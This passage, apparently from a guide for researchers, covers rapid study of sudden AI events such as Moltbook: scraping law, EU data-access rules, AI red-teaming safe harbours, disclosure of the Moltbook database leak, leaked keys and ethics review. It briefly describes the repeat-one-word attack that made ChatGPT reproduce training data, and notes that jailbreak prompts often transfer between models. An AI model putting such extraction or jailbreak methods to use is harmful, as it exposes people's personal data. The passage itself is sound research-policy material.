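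The bigger risk is therefore a claim for breach of contract, which depends on whether the researcher agreed to the site's terms. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit another data company, Bright Data, from collecting public pages while logged out. By that reasoning, *The Moltbook Files* faced less risk of such a claim than Holtz did, because it scraped public pages without logging in. Holtz had to open an account to get an API key, which normally means agreeing to terms. Both rulings came from courts in the western United States, and courts elsewhere could disagree.

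EU copyright law lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a contract can't remove that right. But EU data protection law covers personal data even when they are public, so a European team needs a legal basis for storing a named person's posts. A university lawyer can settle most of these questions before an event by reading the terms of the main platforms and AI companies.

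### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Article 40 provides two routes to this data, explained in the Commission's *FAQs* (2025) and Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025).

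| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a recognised research organisation |
| Where | The platform itself | A national regulator |
| Time allowed | "Without undue delay", with real-time data where technically possible | 80 working days, or longer if the regulator gives reasons |

On both routes, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, children or public health. Researchers outside the EU can apply too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission’s Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, which discusses a draft of the rules.

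Researchers apply for non-public data through an online portal that opened in October 2025. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on the application. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a formal request with a date for giving access. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

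This route is far too slow for work that must be finished within days. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, so a team that applied on 2 February 2026 might have waited until 25 May, or longer with public holidays, just for the regulator to send its request. By then Meta would have owned Moltbook for eleven weeks. The conditions also suit slower research. Researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers, and they must apply again to add a team member or start a new project. The route is better for a later study that checks an early estimate against the company's own records.

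The route for public data could be fast enough, but platforms have resisted it. The European Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers public data. It published preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to provide this data. Researchers can complain if a platform refuses them access, but the Commission doesn't give an opinion on individual cases. A team should therefore apply for access to public data well before an event, giving a study of a particular risk as the reason.

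### Chatbots and agent platforms

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that it was the first generative AI service designated under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet use Article 40 of the Act to get ChatGPT data.

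ChatGPT is designated as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has no separate category for AI platforms (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and it is unclear whether the Act also covers ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think chat might qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If they are right, researchers could request non-public data about it. Access to public data will probably yield little, because most conversations are private.

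Other chatbots come under Article 40 only if they are part of a designated service. Grok's public replies on X are probably covered through X, but Grok's separate app isn't. Moltbook isn't covered either. Even if all 1.6 million of its claimed agents counted as European users, they would be less than 4 per cent of the threshold, and human readers would have to make up the rest. Meta's ownership doesn't change this, because the Commission designates services rather than companies.

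### When a platform closes its data

The Washington election team had used free Twitter data for years before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022 and restricted access. Walters (2024), in *University of Washington tries to weather storm of setbacks for misinformation researchers*, reports that the team could once download 100 million posts a day, but by November 2024 its limit was about 10,000. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024, and the team largely stopped studying Facebook. It had access to Meta's replacement but didn't use it for rapid research because of strict rules on publishing and data use.

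According to Tomson and colleagues, the team found several substitutes. It got access to the commercial tool Brandwatch through an academic collaboration and paid for Open Measures, which covers sites such as Truth Social and Gab. Doctoral students built their own tools for Bluesky and Telegram. On TikTok, one researcher lingered on right-wing videos and another on left-wing ones, and both recorded what the app showed them next.

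A random sample of 10,000 posts is large enough for some purposes, such as estimating a percentage to within about one percentage point. But the team found its posts with search terms and by hand, so its sample wasn't random. Small samples also break up conversations, because a 1 per cent random sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both a given post and a given reply to it. In 2020 the team had mapped how discussion of a COVID conspiracy film spread between communities across millions of tweets, but by 2024 it could no longer make maps like that.

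The team could still use Brandwatch to chart how often chosen terms appeared on X over time, but it had lost a reliable way to compare conversations. "I can't say there's more of this than that," Kate Starbird, one of the centre's founders, told Walters. She could no longer measure whether X had become more toxic. Joey Schafer, a graduate student, said the older data could show that people were discussing ballots in Arizona much more than those in New York or Kansas.

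Tomson and colleagues say that the shortage led to closer reading and to work on more platforms. Those are useful, but they don't replace counting. Researchers could lose access to Moltbook as they did to CrowdTangle, since Meta now owns it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia were still collecting its posts in October 2026, but Gautam and colleagues warn that access may change.

### A safe harbour for testing

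Testing a model carries a different legal risk, because the terms of AI services usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. The company can close a tester's account or, in principle, sue. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced film stills.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows published rules for disclosing flaws. To stop malicious users from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or another trusted body vet applicants, or review suspensions through an open appeals process. Vetting in advance is safer for the company, but it helps in a sudden event only if the research team has already applied.

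A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, wider disclosure programmes at companies and a shared centre to pass reports on. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. Companies also need outside reports to find problems in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

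Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic protect good-faith security research that follows their disclosure policies. Both have also offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards on biological weapons, in programmes that testers must apply to join. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

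Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused. The promise seems meant for evaluators whom a company has accepted, so it may not protect someone who opens an ordinary account on the first day of an event.

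Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities. This arrangement is a limited version of the proposed centre, because outsiders can't report to it directly.

### Telling the developer first

Gal Nagli's team at Wiz first contacted Moltbook about its exposed database by direct message on X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026. The database contained the keys of about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook made its first fix within two hours of Wiz's message and its last a little over three hours after it. Wiz published its findings on 2 February.

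Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same hole as Wiz, and 404 Media reported on it on 31 January. Word was spreading while Moltbook was still making repairs, so waiting weeks to publish would not have protected anyone.

Wiz's timing was sensible because owners needed to know about the leak so they could change any passwords their agents had shared in private messages. One could still argue for waiting another day, until the site had cancelled all the agents' keys.

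Security researchers usually allow much longer. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days, which is longer than most sudden AI events would last.

A team should tell the developer first if publication would help attackers and the developer can fix the problem. For a live leak, a deadline of a day or two is reasonable. If users are in danger and can protect themselves only if they know about the problem, as when a chatbot encourages people to stop their medication, the team should tell the developer and the public at the same time. In either case, the team should save its evidence before contacting the developer.

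### Passwords, owners and consent

Moltbook's public posts also contained secrets. *Agents in the Wild* found 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. Some may have been invented or out of date. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran scripts to check whether the keys and tokens they had found were valid, but couldn't tell for some types. Looking up a cryptocurrency address on a public blockchain is harmless, but logging in with a leaked password or cloud key means using someone's account without permission, which may be a crime. A team that finds a key should leave it untested and report it to the company that issued it, which can cancel it.

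*The Moltbook Files* replaced names, contact details, passwords and keys in the text with placeholders before releasing its data. This changed 0.47 per cent of text fields, or roughly 12,500 if each title, post and comment counts as one field. It kept the original post identifiers and author names so that readers could follow conversations, and it describes the data as privacy-reduced rather than anonymous. The researchers promise to act on removal requests within 30 days.

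This masking can sometimes be undone, because the Moltbook Observatory's archive contains the same platform's posts unmasked. Anyone can look up a masked post's identifier in the archive and, if the post is there, read what the placeholder replaced. Teams that plan to release copies of the same site should agree on what to mask before any of them publishes.

SimulaMet, which runs the Observatory, withheld the network of which agents followed which. Gautam and colleagues explained that clusters in it might reveal which agents shared a human operator. But their list of exported columns includes "owner_x_handle", the X username of an agent's owner. If that column is filled in, it identifies operators far more directly than the network would.

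Gautam and colleagues sought no ethics approval, reasoning that autonomous agents had written everything and that people could not post. Wiz had shown that people could, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes human participation on the site as "not restricted". Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that operators may not have expected or agreed to the archiving of their agents' posts. They compare it to archiving public social media, which is standard practice. The comparison is fair, but researchers who archive people's social media posts normally let an ethics board decide whether the study needs review.

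A US ethics board first asks whether the researchers will interact with living people or obtain private information that identifies them. If they will do neither, the study usually falls outside the board's rules. If they will do either, the board asks whether people will consent, what could happen to them if the data leaked, whether the team needs names, who can open the files and when the team will delete them. A team studying AI agents should count the agents' owners among the people involved when it answers these questions.

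Quoting a post in a preprint can expose its author, even if the post was already public. A remark that ten people saw may reach thousands when a newspaper repeats it, and readers can find the account by searching for the exact words. Paraphrasing protects the author but makes the claim harder to check. A reasonable compromise is to quote agents that have large audiences, paraphrase the rest and keep the originals for reviewers.

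Deleting data involves a similar trade-off. Wiz said it had deleted everything it took from Moltbook's database. That was right for the owners, but now nobody can check Wiz's count of 17,000 owners.

### The campaign against election researchers

The Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about the 2020 US election, became a target because it reported posts to social media companies and exchanged information with officials. Republicans in the House of Representatives opened an investigation in 2023, subpoenaed Stanford and questioned Starbird for four hours.

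The committee argued that the partnership had helped the government suppress speech that the First Amendment prevents it from suppressing directly. It published an email in which a partnership member wrote that the group had been set up "at the request of" a federal cybersecurity agency. Critics also complained that the partnership mostly flagged conservatives. *The Long Fuse*, the partnership's own report, lists 21 Twitter accounts that repeatedly spread false claims, all of them on the right. To show how close the researchers were to the platforms, Walters cites an exchange in which a Twitter executive emailed Starbird about a new policy and Starbird replied that it hadn't come fast enough.

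The researchers answered that they had never removed anything and the companies made their own decisions. Platforms took no action on about 65 per cent of the links the partnership reported. The researchers also denied working on the government's orders, and said that telling a company about a post is itself protected speech. The imbalance between left and right has an innocent explanation, since the president and his supporters were the main people claiming fraud in 2020. But analysts chose which posts to log, so the partnership's tickets can't prove that it treated both sides equally. The criticism of its official contacts is stronger, because even if nobody gave orders, a group that hears from officials and then reports posts to platforms can look like a channel between them.

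The courts have not settled the argument. Walters reports that Louisiana sued Starbird and that the Supreme Court found the state had no standing to sue. This seems to merge two cases. *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case that reached the Supreme Court, was against federal officials, and the court dismissed it in June 2024 without deciding whether anyone had censored speech. Two private plaintiffs brought the suit that named Starbird. One was Jim Hoft, founder of *The Gateway Pundit*, a website that probably helped the overseas-voting rumour spread in 2024.

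The pressure had a large effect even without a final ruling. Stanford faced heavy legal costs. Its observatory lost its leaders and had wound down its election work by June 2024. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said other work, including research on child safety, would continue. The University of Washington paid for its researchers' legal defence, and a staff member told Tomson and colleagues that this support was critical to getting through the attacks.

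X used a different legal argument against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hate speech on the site. X sued the Center for breach of contract in July 2023, alleging that it had scraped the platform and used another organisation's login to Brandwatch, and that its reports had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The Center later sampled Grok's images on X in January 2026. Any team that borrows a commercial tool, as the Washington team did, should check that the contract names the team as a user.

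In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including the Center's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed. Ahmed lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

For the 2024 election, the Washington team had no dealings with platforms, law enforcement or political parties. It occasionally asked election officials how procedures worked, and it released its findings to everyone at the same time. It had access to lawyers and communications consultants, trained students in digital security and arranged free sessions with a psychologist. These changes answered the strongest criticism, but the team could no longer get dangerous falsehoods removed quickly by reporting them to platforms.

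A team studying AI can't fully copy this, because often only the developer can stop the harm. It can report its findings without asking for anyone's posts or accounts to be removed, and publish a log of those reports once the danger has passed. It should also assume that opponents may one day read its emails. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project.
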